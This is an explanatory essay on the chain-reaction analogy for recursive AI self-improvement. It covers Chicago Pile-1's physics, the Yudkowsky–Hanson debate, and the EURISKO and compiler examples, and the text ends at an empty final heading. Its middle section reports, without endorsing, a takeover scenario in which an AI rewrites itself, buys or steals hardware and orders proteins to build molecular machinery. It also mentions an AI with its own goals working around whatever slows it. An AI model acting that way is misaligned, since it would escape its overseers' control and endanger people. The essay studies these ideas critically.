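# The nuclear chain-reaction analogy for recursive self-improvement

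## The first nuclear reactor and the idea of self-improving AI

The nuclear chain-reaction analogy compares two processes whose output goes back in as input. In a pile of uranium, one splitting atom can cause others to split. In AI development, software that helps researchers build a better version may also speed up work on the version after that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, brought the story of the first reactor into the AI debate in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. The comparison interests people because a uranium pile behaves very differently above and below a certain threshold.

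### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. A nucleus of uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, can split into two lighter nuclei when it is struck by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. The split releases energy and more neutrons. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's reactor patent, *Neutronic Reactor* (1955), puts the yield at slightly more than two neutrons per fission. If each of those neutrons split another nucleus, the number of fissions would more than double at each step.

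In a real pile, more than half of the neutrons are lost without causing fission. Uranium nuclei, mostly those of the more common uranium-238, capture some without splitting. The pile's other materials and impurities absorb more, and the rest escape through the surface. Fermi and Szilard followed a batch of 100 fast neutrons through a pile of uranium and graphite. About 72 of them survive to enter a lump of uranium at low speed, and the fissions they cause yield 100 new fast neutrons, so the batch replaces itself. The next batch would number about 97 if 70 survived and about 103 if 74 did.

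Physicists summarize this with the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. A pile is subcritical when k is below one, critical when k equals one, and supercritical when k is above one. Each step from a fission to the fissions it causes is called a generation.

Even a subcritical pile has some activity, because uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously and release a steady trickle of stray neutrons, which act as an external source. Each stray neutron starts a chain in which every generation is k times the size of the last, so the whole chain adds up to 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, or 1/(1 − k). Physicists call this sum the multiplication, and *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of wartime measurements, gives the same formula. Counting the first neutron, the chain totals ten neutrons at k =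 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. The pile grows much more active as k nears one, but for any fixed k below one the activity rises to a definite level and stays there. When k is above one, the sum has no finite value because each generation is larger than the one before, and the activity grows exponentially until something intervenes.

Adding material raises k because volume grows faster than surface area, so a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the outside. The graphite is a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Neutrons leave a fission at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, and about a hundred collisions with carbon atoms are enough to slow one down. The arrangement of the uranium and graphite also affects k. Fermi and Szilard calculated that fine uranium oxide powder mixed into perfectly pure graphite would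 reach a k of only about 0.785 even in an infinitely large pile, so no amount of the mixture would sustain a reaction. Lumps of oxide spaced through graphite had reached about 1.04.

The operators controlled the pile with cadmium, a metal that readily absorbs neutrons. Pushing a cadmium-covered rod into the pile removes neutrons and lowers k, while withdrawing the rod leaves more neutrons for the uranium. In a 1952 newspaper article, which the U.S. Department of Energy reprinted in *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi compared the pile to a rubbish heap that catches fire by itself, and the rods to a pipe of cold water running through the heap.

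### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group built the first reactor in November 1942, in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's Stagg Field. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to make an atomic bomb. Crews stacked layers of graphite bricks, many of which held lumps of uranium. The finished pile contained about six tons of uranium metal and much more uranium oxide. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* puts the graphite at almost 400 tons.

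They knew when the pile was nearing the critical size because every night they left a piece of indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi's technical report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), lists the results, some of which appear here.

| Layers in place | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared, divided by activity |
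|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The middle column rises steeply and is hard to extrapolate by eye. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity. The result falls steadily and reaches zero at the critical size, where stray neutrons alone would drive the activity to infinity. His curve reached zero at about the 56th layer, and Yudkowsky places the calculated point between layers 56 and 57. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled the 51st layer instead in a 1965 interview kept by the Nuclear Museum, but said he did not remember exactly. Fermi's table is better evidence because it gives finite readings at layers 51 and 54.

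The crew stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size, on the evening of 1 December. Cadmium strips in slots suppressed the reaction. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile subcritical, as Smyth also records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb programme.

*The First Reactor* gives the fullest timetable for 2 December, based on interviews with more than a dozen of those present and on the paper trace from the neutron recorder. In the morning the team withdrew all the rods but one. At 10:37 Fermi told George Weil, the physicist handling the last rod, to pull it out until 13 feet remained inside. The counters clicked faster and the recorder's pen moved up. Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the trace would level off there, which it did. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, then further at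 about 11:15 and 11:25, and after each step the activity climbed to a new level and stopped. Shortly after 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

They resumed at two o'clock. At 2:50 the team pulled the rod out another foot, the counters nearly jammed, and they had to change the scale of the recorder. At 3:20 they pulled it out six more inches, and the trace levelled off again. At 3:25 Fermi asked for another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." He worked out the rate of rise on his slide rule, repeated the calculation a few minutes later and found that the growth was exponential. At 3:53 he called for the emergency rod and the reaction stopped. The pile had reached a power of about half a watt.

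Fermi gave k as 1.0006 with all the cadmium out, and the government histories give the same value. At that value, 10,000 fissions led on average to 10,006 more. The growth was slow enough to follow by hand because a small share of neutrons, called delayed neutrons, emerge seconds to minutes after fission, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once.

Several other details are less certain. A footnote in *The First Reactor* credits Anderson with correcting the time of the decisive withdrawal from 3:25 to 3:36, which is now the official time. If the shutdown time of 3:53 is right, the run lasted 17 minutes, not the famous 28. Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to Fermi's laboratory, gives 3:53 as the time the reaction became self-sustaining, after 28 minutes, rather than the time it was shut down. A Nuclear Museum history says Fermi's team shut the pile off after less than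 five minutes, though perhaps that counts only the time near full power. In *The First Reactor*, Fermi orders the rod in, but Fermi himself wrote that the automatic safety device ended the run.

The figure most often repeated in the AI debate is the growth in the reactor's radioactivity. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the radioactivity doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. The multiplication is correct, since 28 minutes allow 14 doublings and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. But Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled roughly every minute and the relaxation time (the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7) was about two minutes. A two-minute relaxation time means a doubling time of about 1.4 minutes, so someone may have mistaken the relaxation time for the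 doubling time. The rod may also have been partly in during the first run, which would have slowed the growth considerably. With one of the control strips only a centimetre past its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

The 16,000-fold rise is harder to defend. By Fermi's formula for converting foil activity into power, a run that ended at half a watt after growing 16,000-fold must have begun at about 130 counts per minute. The unfinished pile had passed that level at around its 24th layer. By the afternoon of 2 December the finished pile was far more active, with no more than a foot of control rod left to withdraw before it went critical. At layer 54 it had been running at about 0.003 watts on stray neutrons alone, and half a watt is less than 200 times as much. The true rise was probably about a hundredfold, perhaps less, and 16,000 seems to be the product of two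 round numbers that nobody checked against the power. The qualitative account does not depend on that figure. At every setting below critical the trace levelled off where Fermi said it would, and after the last withdrawal it kept climbing until the rods went back in.

### AI that helps to build AI

The idea of self-improving AI is older than any AI system that could improve itself. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising.

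Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. A program that makes itself faster once and then stops has improved itself, but not recursively. People differ on how much of the work the AI must do. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

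Partial versions of self-improving AI exist. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its software, and it says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of that code goes into building the next Claude. But Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers have to check the code line by line, because the model too often invents something that does not work, and that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

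The effect of such a loop depends on how much each round of work improves the system. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further cognitive ability is gained by using existing ability to improve it. This can involve running more computers, building faster ones or finding better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory devotes a year of its AI system's work to improving that system, and the new version does research 10 percent faster. The 10 percent is the return on that year. The next year's work, done by the faster system, might bring another 10 percent, or 20, or only 2 if the easy improvements have already been made.

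A single number determined how the uranium pile would behave, and Fermi could measure it in advance. The pile's behaviour changed when that number passed one. Does AI that improves AI have a similar threshold?

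## The argument from the pile and its four premises

Within a decade of the first reactor, mathematicians were asking whether thinking machines might have a critical size. Their versions of the idea differ from the modern one in what multiplies.

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

Alan Turing made the comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, which Ada Lovelace had raised a century earlier when writing about Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. Turing allowed that a machine might respond to an idea someone put into it and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to a pile below the critical size, with the idea corresponding to a neutron that enters from outside and causes a disturbance that dies away.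 In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably grow until it destroyed the pile.

Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to one prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical minds, which a single idea can lead to a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" and left the question open. He did not claim that the passage was a convincing argument.

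Turing's version stays close to the physics. Each event is an idea, and a generation is the step from one idea to the ideas it prompts. A supercritical mind in Turing's sense produces a long chain of ideas without getting any smarter, just as a burst of neutrons leaves the pile no larger. The chain would become self-improvement only if some of the ideas were about building a better mind and those ideas worked.

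John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, described a different threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He noted that machine tools are more complicated than the things they make, but that living things descend from much simpler ancestors. He concluded that there must be a critical size below which machines can make only simpler machines and above which they can make machines more complex than themselves. Above that size, the process can become explosive. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

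According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection can begin. If so, "explosive" did not imply that the process was fast, since life on Earth passed that threshold billions of years before humans evolved.

Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed humans at everything, including machine design. His argument doesn't involve a pile or a critical number. It has a gap, because each machine might design a better one while the improvements shrink. If each gain were half the previous one, the total would never exceed twice the first gain.

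The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The thesis is that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. If each gain is counted by its size, this is equivalent to k being exactly one in the pile.

### Yudkowsky's first versions

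Yudkowsky had already told the Fermi story before the November 2008 essay, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a paper he drafted in 2006 and Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic published in their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He suggested there that an AI's abilities could jump once it passed "some threshold of criticality", and he called the pile "loosely analogous".

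He drew two lessons from the story. The first was that people cannot judge how fast a finished AI will improve from how fast AI research has gone. Physicists took years to build the first pile, but once it existed, events in it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions. The second was that an improvement that triggers an average of 0.9994 further improvements is hugely different from one that triggers 1.0006, even though the physicists moved the pile between those two values by adding material slowly and steadily.

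Yudkowsky also described other ways AI could seem to jump in ability, none of which requires a feedback loop. Hominid brains grew gradually, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. A promising demonstration might attract enough money for a thousand times as much computing power. People might also overlook AI's progress below the human level, because they regard everything duller than a dull person as simply dull, and then be startled when AI passes them.

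By November 2008 Yudkowsky was debating Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an explosive rise in an AI's ability. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* explains how steady effort can produce what looks like a discontinuity. Sometimes one thing leads to something quite different, as farming led to trade, debt records and writing. Sometimes a single insight, such as calculus, makes many problems easier to solve. The pile was his example of a cycle, in which output returns as input and the same step repeats. He conceded that such a regular process seems unlikely to produce surprises.

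He called the analogy with self-improving AI inexact because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each cycle needs a new invention. But he suggested that if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, an observer could look at the process as a whole and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

One reader, whom other commenters called Tyrrell, replied that the story established nothing Hanson would have disputed. Hanson could agree that cycles sometimes cause discontinuities and still consider Yudkowsky's scenario improbable. Tyrrell also pointed out that Fermi, the hero of the story, had a well-tested model and a precise prediction. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky but admitted that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that quantified his predictions, so the story was only an argument for plausibility. That seems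 a fair assessment of the essay.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim a week later. According to a summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December 2008, a process that is good at improving other processes will either flatline or go "FOOM" when applied to itself, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. A compiler flatlines because it can optimize its own code once and then has nothing left to do. EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules, also stalled after a while. Yudkowsky thought that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared this to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

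Phil Goetz objected that this argument is convincing only if the process contains no negative feedback. Reactor physics supports his objection. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* mentions that engineers can design a reactor so that the reaction slows down when it overheats. If k is above one in such a reactor, the power rises and the heat lowers k until it settles at one. A fixed k is very unlikely to be exactly one, but negative feedback can bring a changing k to that value. In AI research, the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement might have the same effect.

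### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky was more careful in 2013. In *New report*, he announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a more coherent successor to the debate with Hanson. He retold the Fermi story in the paper and noted in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent. "No argument by analogy is intended," he wrote, explaining that he only wanted a simple process to start from. He still sorted the main positions in the debate by their value of k.

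Chicago Pile-1 had a k of 1.0006 counting all its neutrons, but by Yudkowsky's figures only about 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed ones. A pile is prompt critical when it can sustain itself on prompt neutrons alone, and above that point it grows far faster. In a nuclear explosion, k might be around 2.3. Yudkowsky's terms are looser than a physicist's. He uses "critical" for a k slightly above one and "supercritical" only for a prompt k far above one.

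He called the case where k is below one the intelligence fizzle. According to the argument, for most interesting problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and the easy discoveries run out quickly. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself therefore gets a return of only log(w). If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, the first return is 3, the second is about 3.0013, and the third exceeds the second by less than a millionth. Each gain is about 0.0004 times the one before.

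The result would be similar if each return multiplied the available work instead of adding a small amount to a large stock. If a return of 3 tripled the work available for the next round, the returns would run 3, 3.48, 3.54 and settle near 3.55.

In Yudkowsky's scenario for this argument, engineers can build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but it achieves little because von Neumann's generation already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one. Humans remain cheaper for most skilled work, chipmakers lose their reason to build new factories, and life continues much as before for centuries.

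k can also be below one in much less bleak scenarios. At k = 0.9, each improvement human researchers make leads to ten in total, counting the original. An AI industry could therefore be subcritical and still advance several times faster than it would without AI's help. Anthropic's reliance on Claude for most of its new code is evidence against the bleak scenario, but is compatible with a k above or below one.

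In the intelligence combustion scenario, k is slightly above one. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, although the economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries. On this view, nothing special happens when some of the thinkers are AIs, and no single AI matters much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. As AI gets cheaper, it does more of the world's work, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, but said Hanson had not confirmed the description.

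The step from exponential growth to a k slightly above one is weaker than it looks, because k measures growth per generation, not per year. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year has a k of about 1.035 if a generation lasts one year, but about 2 if it lasts twenty, so growth figures alone don't determine k. Combustion would not necessarily feel gradual either. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles once every month to once every year. Doubling monthly would make it about 4,000 times larger within a year.

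Yudkowsky's third case is the intelligence explosion, with a prompt k well above one. Part of his evidence is that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each substantial gain in cognitive performance. In a footnote he called this comparison incredibly oversimplified. The rest of his argument is that humans invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to do the equivalent of both, so its growth should be much steeper.

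In this scenario, the first AI to achieve lasting returns on reinvestment rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. Yudkowsky calls this AI prompt critical because it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time the quick improvements run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email, and use them to make molecular machinery. It then uses that machinery to build faster processors.

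Yudkowsky warned that placing the three cases on one spectrum combines several separate questions, and that people could dispute the steps from each argument to its scenario. He also considered the AI case more worrying than the pile, because an AI with its own goals might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, whereas a uranium pile does not resist a cadmium rod. For this reason he thought the growth of such a system was a question of economics more than physics.

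### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the pile in the online material for their 2025 book. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers its title question with "Probably." It responds to people who are reassured by smooth charts, such as the one kept by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the neutron multiplication factor also rises smoothly from just below one to just above it, but the reaction dies out below one and runs away above one. They call this a threshold effect and say feedback loops, including AIs that build smarter AIs, often cause such effects.

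The argument's main evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but similar in gross anatomy, and only humans have been to the moon. This is some evidence that a modest change in a brain can greatly change what an animal can do. It is not evidence that a self-improvement loop can pass its threshold, because humans did not reach the moon by redesigning their brains. An AI might also cross a threshold in ability because its developers made it larger, without improving itself.

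*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* also argues that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the process in advance. In its imaginary dialogue, Simplicio says that stacking bricks must be safe because every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. Salviati answers that the limit may still be high, since a bullet also has a maximum speed and can still go through skin. This is correct, but it leaves open how high the limit is. Fermi could calculate what would happen past the threshold for uranium, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

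The main argument of their book, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on the threshold. They think this would happen whether AI improved quickly or slowly. A possible threshold only adds urgency, because people who wait for obvious signs of danger might have little time left.

### The four premises

None of these works sets out the argument step by step. A full version needs four premises:

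1. Improvements to AI cause further improvements, at some average rate that can play the part of k.
2. When that rate passes one, the outcome changes abruptly.
3. Each cycle is fast compared with human reactions.
4. Adding capability carries the rate past one and keeps it there long enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, steady work on AI will at some point make it far more capable before people have time to respond.

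The premise about an average rate is easy to overlook because it plainly holds for uranium, where fissions are similar enough to average over. Software improvements vary in size, and a growing number of ever smaller ones might amount to very little. Yudkowsky, in his phrase about standing a long way back from the AI, concedes that k could be at best a rough average.

In the premise about passing one, "abruptly" can mean two things. The first is a change in long-run behavior. With a fixed k and a steady external source, activity levels off when k is below one and grows without limit when k is above it. This is simple arithmetic, and it applies to improvements as well as neutrons. The second is a sudden change that an observer would see at the moment of crossing, which does not follow from the first. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes this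 point about feedback loops in AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity, although growth could become so fast that it looked like one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is among those who doubt that anything abrupt has to happen at one.

Chicago Pile-1 did not satisfy the premise about speed. Its activity took a minute or two to double, which left Fermi time to check his calculations and order a shutdown. The pile's multiplication factor therefore passed one while the reaction stayed under control. Yudkowsky expects AI to be faster because transistors, like nuclear reactions, work much faster than human neurons. But a cycle of improvement may also include experiments, training and chip manufacturing, and the speed of a transistor does not determine how long those take.

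The pile offers the least guidance on whether capability would push the rate past one and hold it there. Fermi's crew raised k from outside by adding layers and pulling out rods, whereas self-improving AI would have to raise its own k, or at least keep it from falling. It might do this better than uranium because it could look for ways around obstacles. But it could also run out of easy improvements, while the half-watt run used almost none of the pile's uranium. How long is "long enough" also depends on the rate. At a k of 2, ten generations multiply the activity about a thousandfold, while at 1.0006 they add 0.6 percent.

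Only the prediction of an explosion depends on all four premises. People who expect a fizzle reject the premise that capability raises the rate above one. It is also possible to accept that the rate is above one but expect combustion, by denying that the cycles are too fast for people to follow.

### Illustration, proof and forecast

People use the pile for three purposes, and how much of the argument must hold depends on the purpose. The first is illustration. The pile helps readers picture a loop that can either die out or grow, and it provides convenient names for positions in the debate. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he was using it this way. This use needs only the premise that improvements cause further improvements at some average rate, because k has no meaning without such a rate. The illustration can be useful even if AI turns out to be far below the threshold.

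The pile can also be used to show that smooth causes sometimes have abrupt effects. One working reactor is enough to refute the assumption that 57 layers cannot behave very differently from 56. This argument needs the premise about passing one to be true only of uranium, and it is true in the sense that activity levels off below one and keeps growing above it. The argument needs no premise about AI unless one wants to conclude that AI could behave the same way, which requires adding that AI improvement is a loop with its own average rate. The pile is a good reply to someone who thinks a smooth chart guarantees a smooth future, but a poor one to Hanson, who could accept everything about the pile and still consider an explosion unlikely.

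A forecast of runaway growth in AI needs all four premises, and each premise needs evidence about AI itself. Yudkowsky admitted in 2013 that nobody understood how AI improves well enough to give "Fermi-style verdicts" on when growth would stop levelling off. He hoped people could still answer the rougher question of whether adding capability would eventually set off rapid growth.

Nuclear history can also make the forecast look stronger than it is. Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) notes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace points out that this jump is unrelated to the analogy, which is about a single pile going from nearly inert to highly reactive. Older explosives depended on chain reactions too. Bombs became so much more powerful because their makers switched from chemical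 to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength available, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

In his early paper, Yudkowsky said he assumed large jumps partly because this was the cautious assumption, although he also thought them probable. Someone who plans for an explosion out of caution needs to show only that the chance of all four premises being true is too large to ignore, not that they are all likely to be true.

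## What plays the part of a neutron

To calculate a multiplication factor for AI, someone would have to decide what counts as one improvement and which later improvements it caused. Neither decision is hard for physicists studying uranium. Neutrons are identical, and each one disappears when a nucleus absorbs it, so physicists know what to count and when to stop counting it.

### Counting improvements

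Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he imagined someone who turns a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes and starts again. An economist can measure this cycle because it repeats and everything in it has a price in potatoes. Scientific discoveries have no common unit, and each happens only once. Repeating Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

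This is why he called the analogy with a pile inexact and proposed to speak only of an AI's average factor. But the average depends on the unit. Suppose ten improvements each make an AI faster by 1 percent of its original speed. They lead to twelve more that each add half a percent, and later rounds continue in the same proportions. If we count improvements, k is 1.2 and they multiply forever. But k is only 0.6 if we measure the speed they add, so the AI never becomes more than 25 percent faster than it was originally.

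A useful k would therefore have to weight each improvement by how much it helps produce the next ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on self-improving AI, describes measuring intelligence as extremely thorny. Some recent models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. This provides a unit, but the paper points out that such models describe an explosion of labour and leave out the possibility that the AI also gets smarter.

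An average is also stable only when it covers enough events. At half a watt, Chicago Pile-1 had about 15 billion fissions per second, so the random differences between them cancelled out and Fermi could give k to four decimal places. An AI laboratory might make 100 notable improvements in a year, of which 99 lead to nothing and one leads to 90 more. Its k would be 0.9 for that year, but zero without that one lucky discovery. Yudkowsky's point about single insights suggests that AI research may well be this lopsided, in which case last year's average is a poor guide to next year's.

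### A compiler that speeds itself up

The day after that essay, Yudkowsky applied the idea to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code that runs faster. An ordinary one gains only once from compiling itself, so he considered a compiler that runs out of time before trying every optimization it knows. A faster version would get through more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, the second does 20 percent more optimizing and produces a version 24 percent faster than the original. The third reaches 24.8 percent, and later versions approach a limit of 25 percent.

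Each pass starts from the original source code and adds 0.2 times the speed of the compiler doing the work:

new speed = 1 + 0.2 × old speed

The speeds are 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on. The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. They form a geometric series:

20 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25

The same calculation applies to stray neutrons in a subcritical pile. The programmers' original work supplies the first 20 points, and the feedback adds only five.

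The answer depends on each pass starting over. If each pass instead made the previous version 20 percent faster, the speeds would be 1.2, 1.44 and 1.728. The gains would be 20, 24 and 28.8 points, and k would be 1.2. The first pass gives a 20 percent gain in both cases, so someone who saw only that pass could not tell whether the compiler was far below the threshold or above it. Real compilers would soon run out of optimizations, and Yudkowsky called even his own version unrealistic because it assumed that extra optimizing always brings the same rate of improvement.

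Real compilers have improved slowly. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 essay that criticises the chain-reaction model, cites an estimate that compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers, and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with decimals. That is about 4 and 7 percent a year, with human researchers supplying the new ideas.

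### EURISKO

EURISKO came closer to improving itself. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it as the successor to AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by modifying short pieces of code. EURISKO could also modify its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and later produced one about cases close to extremes. Some heuristics modified other heuristics, and EURISKO could modify those too. It designed the fleets that won a tournament of the war game *Traveller*, but its improvements gradually stopped.

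Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) uses the term "hit rate" for the share of modifications that produce something new and useful. The hit rate helps determine k, as the share of neutrons that split another nucleus does in fission. If each new heuristic led EURISKO to try 50 modifications, a hit rate of 1 in 100 would give a k of 0.5, and a hit rate of 1 in 25 would give a k of 2.

AM's hit rate was high at first because a small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful definition. It fell as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. EURISKO's hit rate was worse, since some of its heuristics ran to more than a page of code, and modifying them almost always produced useless rules. Over several years Lenat changed how the program stored its heuristics, dividing them into smaller labelled parts and reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to three.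 The old methods of modification then began to produce many useful heuristics again.

EURISKO also damaged itself. Its attempts to rewrite its central control code always introduced bugs. One of its new heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should delete them, but this heuristic was among the first it deleted.

Lenat's help acted as an external source. According to the journalist George Johnson, Lenat left EURISKO running each night and checked the results in the morning, sometimes encouraging the most promising ideas and removing mistakes. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the *Traveller* win and EURISKO 40 percent. In a subcritical system that has settled at a steady level, the share of events that come from outside is 1 − k, so these figures would imply a k of about 0.4. This is only a rough illustration, because credit for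 winning a game is not a count of improvements, but it fits a program that needed steady help.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, since it changed its heuristics either blindly or by simple rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, instead blamed a lack of knowledge, and compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. They argued that a program with little knowledge learns slowly, so people should first type in roughly a million items of common knowledge. They expected this to take about 200 person-years and $50 million over a decade, after which the program could learn faster by reading.

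Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson's summary of the theory, which says that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat's project, Cyc, did not become able to teach itself within the decade. Today's language models became far more capable by training on enormous amounts of text, which supports Lenat's emphasis on knowledge, though not his plan to enter it by hand.

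Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program's discoveries will stop unless it can use its new concepts as material for the next ones. One of AM's most important steps was from lists of objects to the idea of number. The heuristic behind that step could not work on the kind of concept it had just produced, so AM used it only once, though the idea of number did lead AM to addition and multiplication by other routes. An improvement can therefore be very valuable and still contribute little to k if the system cannot build on it.

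### The computer mouse

Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not take over the world. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help them build better tools, which sounds like recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give people a 10 percent advantage at some kinds of work, but a mouse does not design better mice. So k was below one, and further progress still took a lot of human labour. He added that the outcome might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

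Hanson doubted the 10 percent figure and asked whether modern office workers were only that much more productive than those of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools matters.

*Why AI may not foom* explains why that part can be small. If programmers spend 5 percent of their time looking through code, a tool that makes this instant speeds up their overall work by only about 5 percent. A tool that halves the time speeds it up by 2.6 percent. The programmers can then design 1.026 new tools in the time they once needed to design one, so each tool leads to about 0.026 of an extra tool per round of design.

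More generally, Hanson asked why only changes to our mental architecture should count as recursive, when many other innovations also give people something new that they can deliberately change, and each of these makes it easier to improve everything else. He noted that such innovations could in principle speed up growth, but that the growth rate has very rarely changed.

The definition of k is not limited to changes to a mind. Suppose each improvement in computer chips leads on average to half an improvement in chip-design software, and each improvement in the software leads on average to three in chips. Each trip around this loop multiplies the number of improvements by 1.5, but someone looking only for software that rewrites itself would miss it, because neither technology improves itself.

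Yudkowsky still has a reason to treat minds as special, but the difference is one of degree. A computer mouse helps with a small part of research, whereas a better mind helps with most of it. The same distinction applies to AI that improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists early examples, including an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. That discovery resembles the mouse because it can make AI cheaper to run without making it better at finding the next algorithm. More recent systems write code and run experiments. These tasks make up more of AI research, so getting better at them should raise k by more.

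### When the fuel and the neutrons are the same thing

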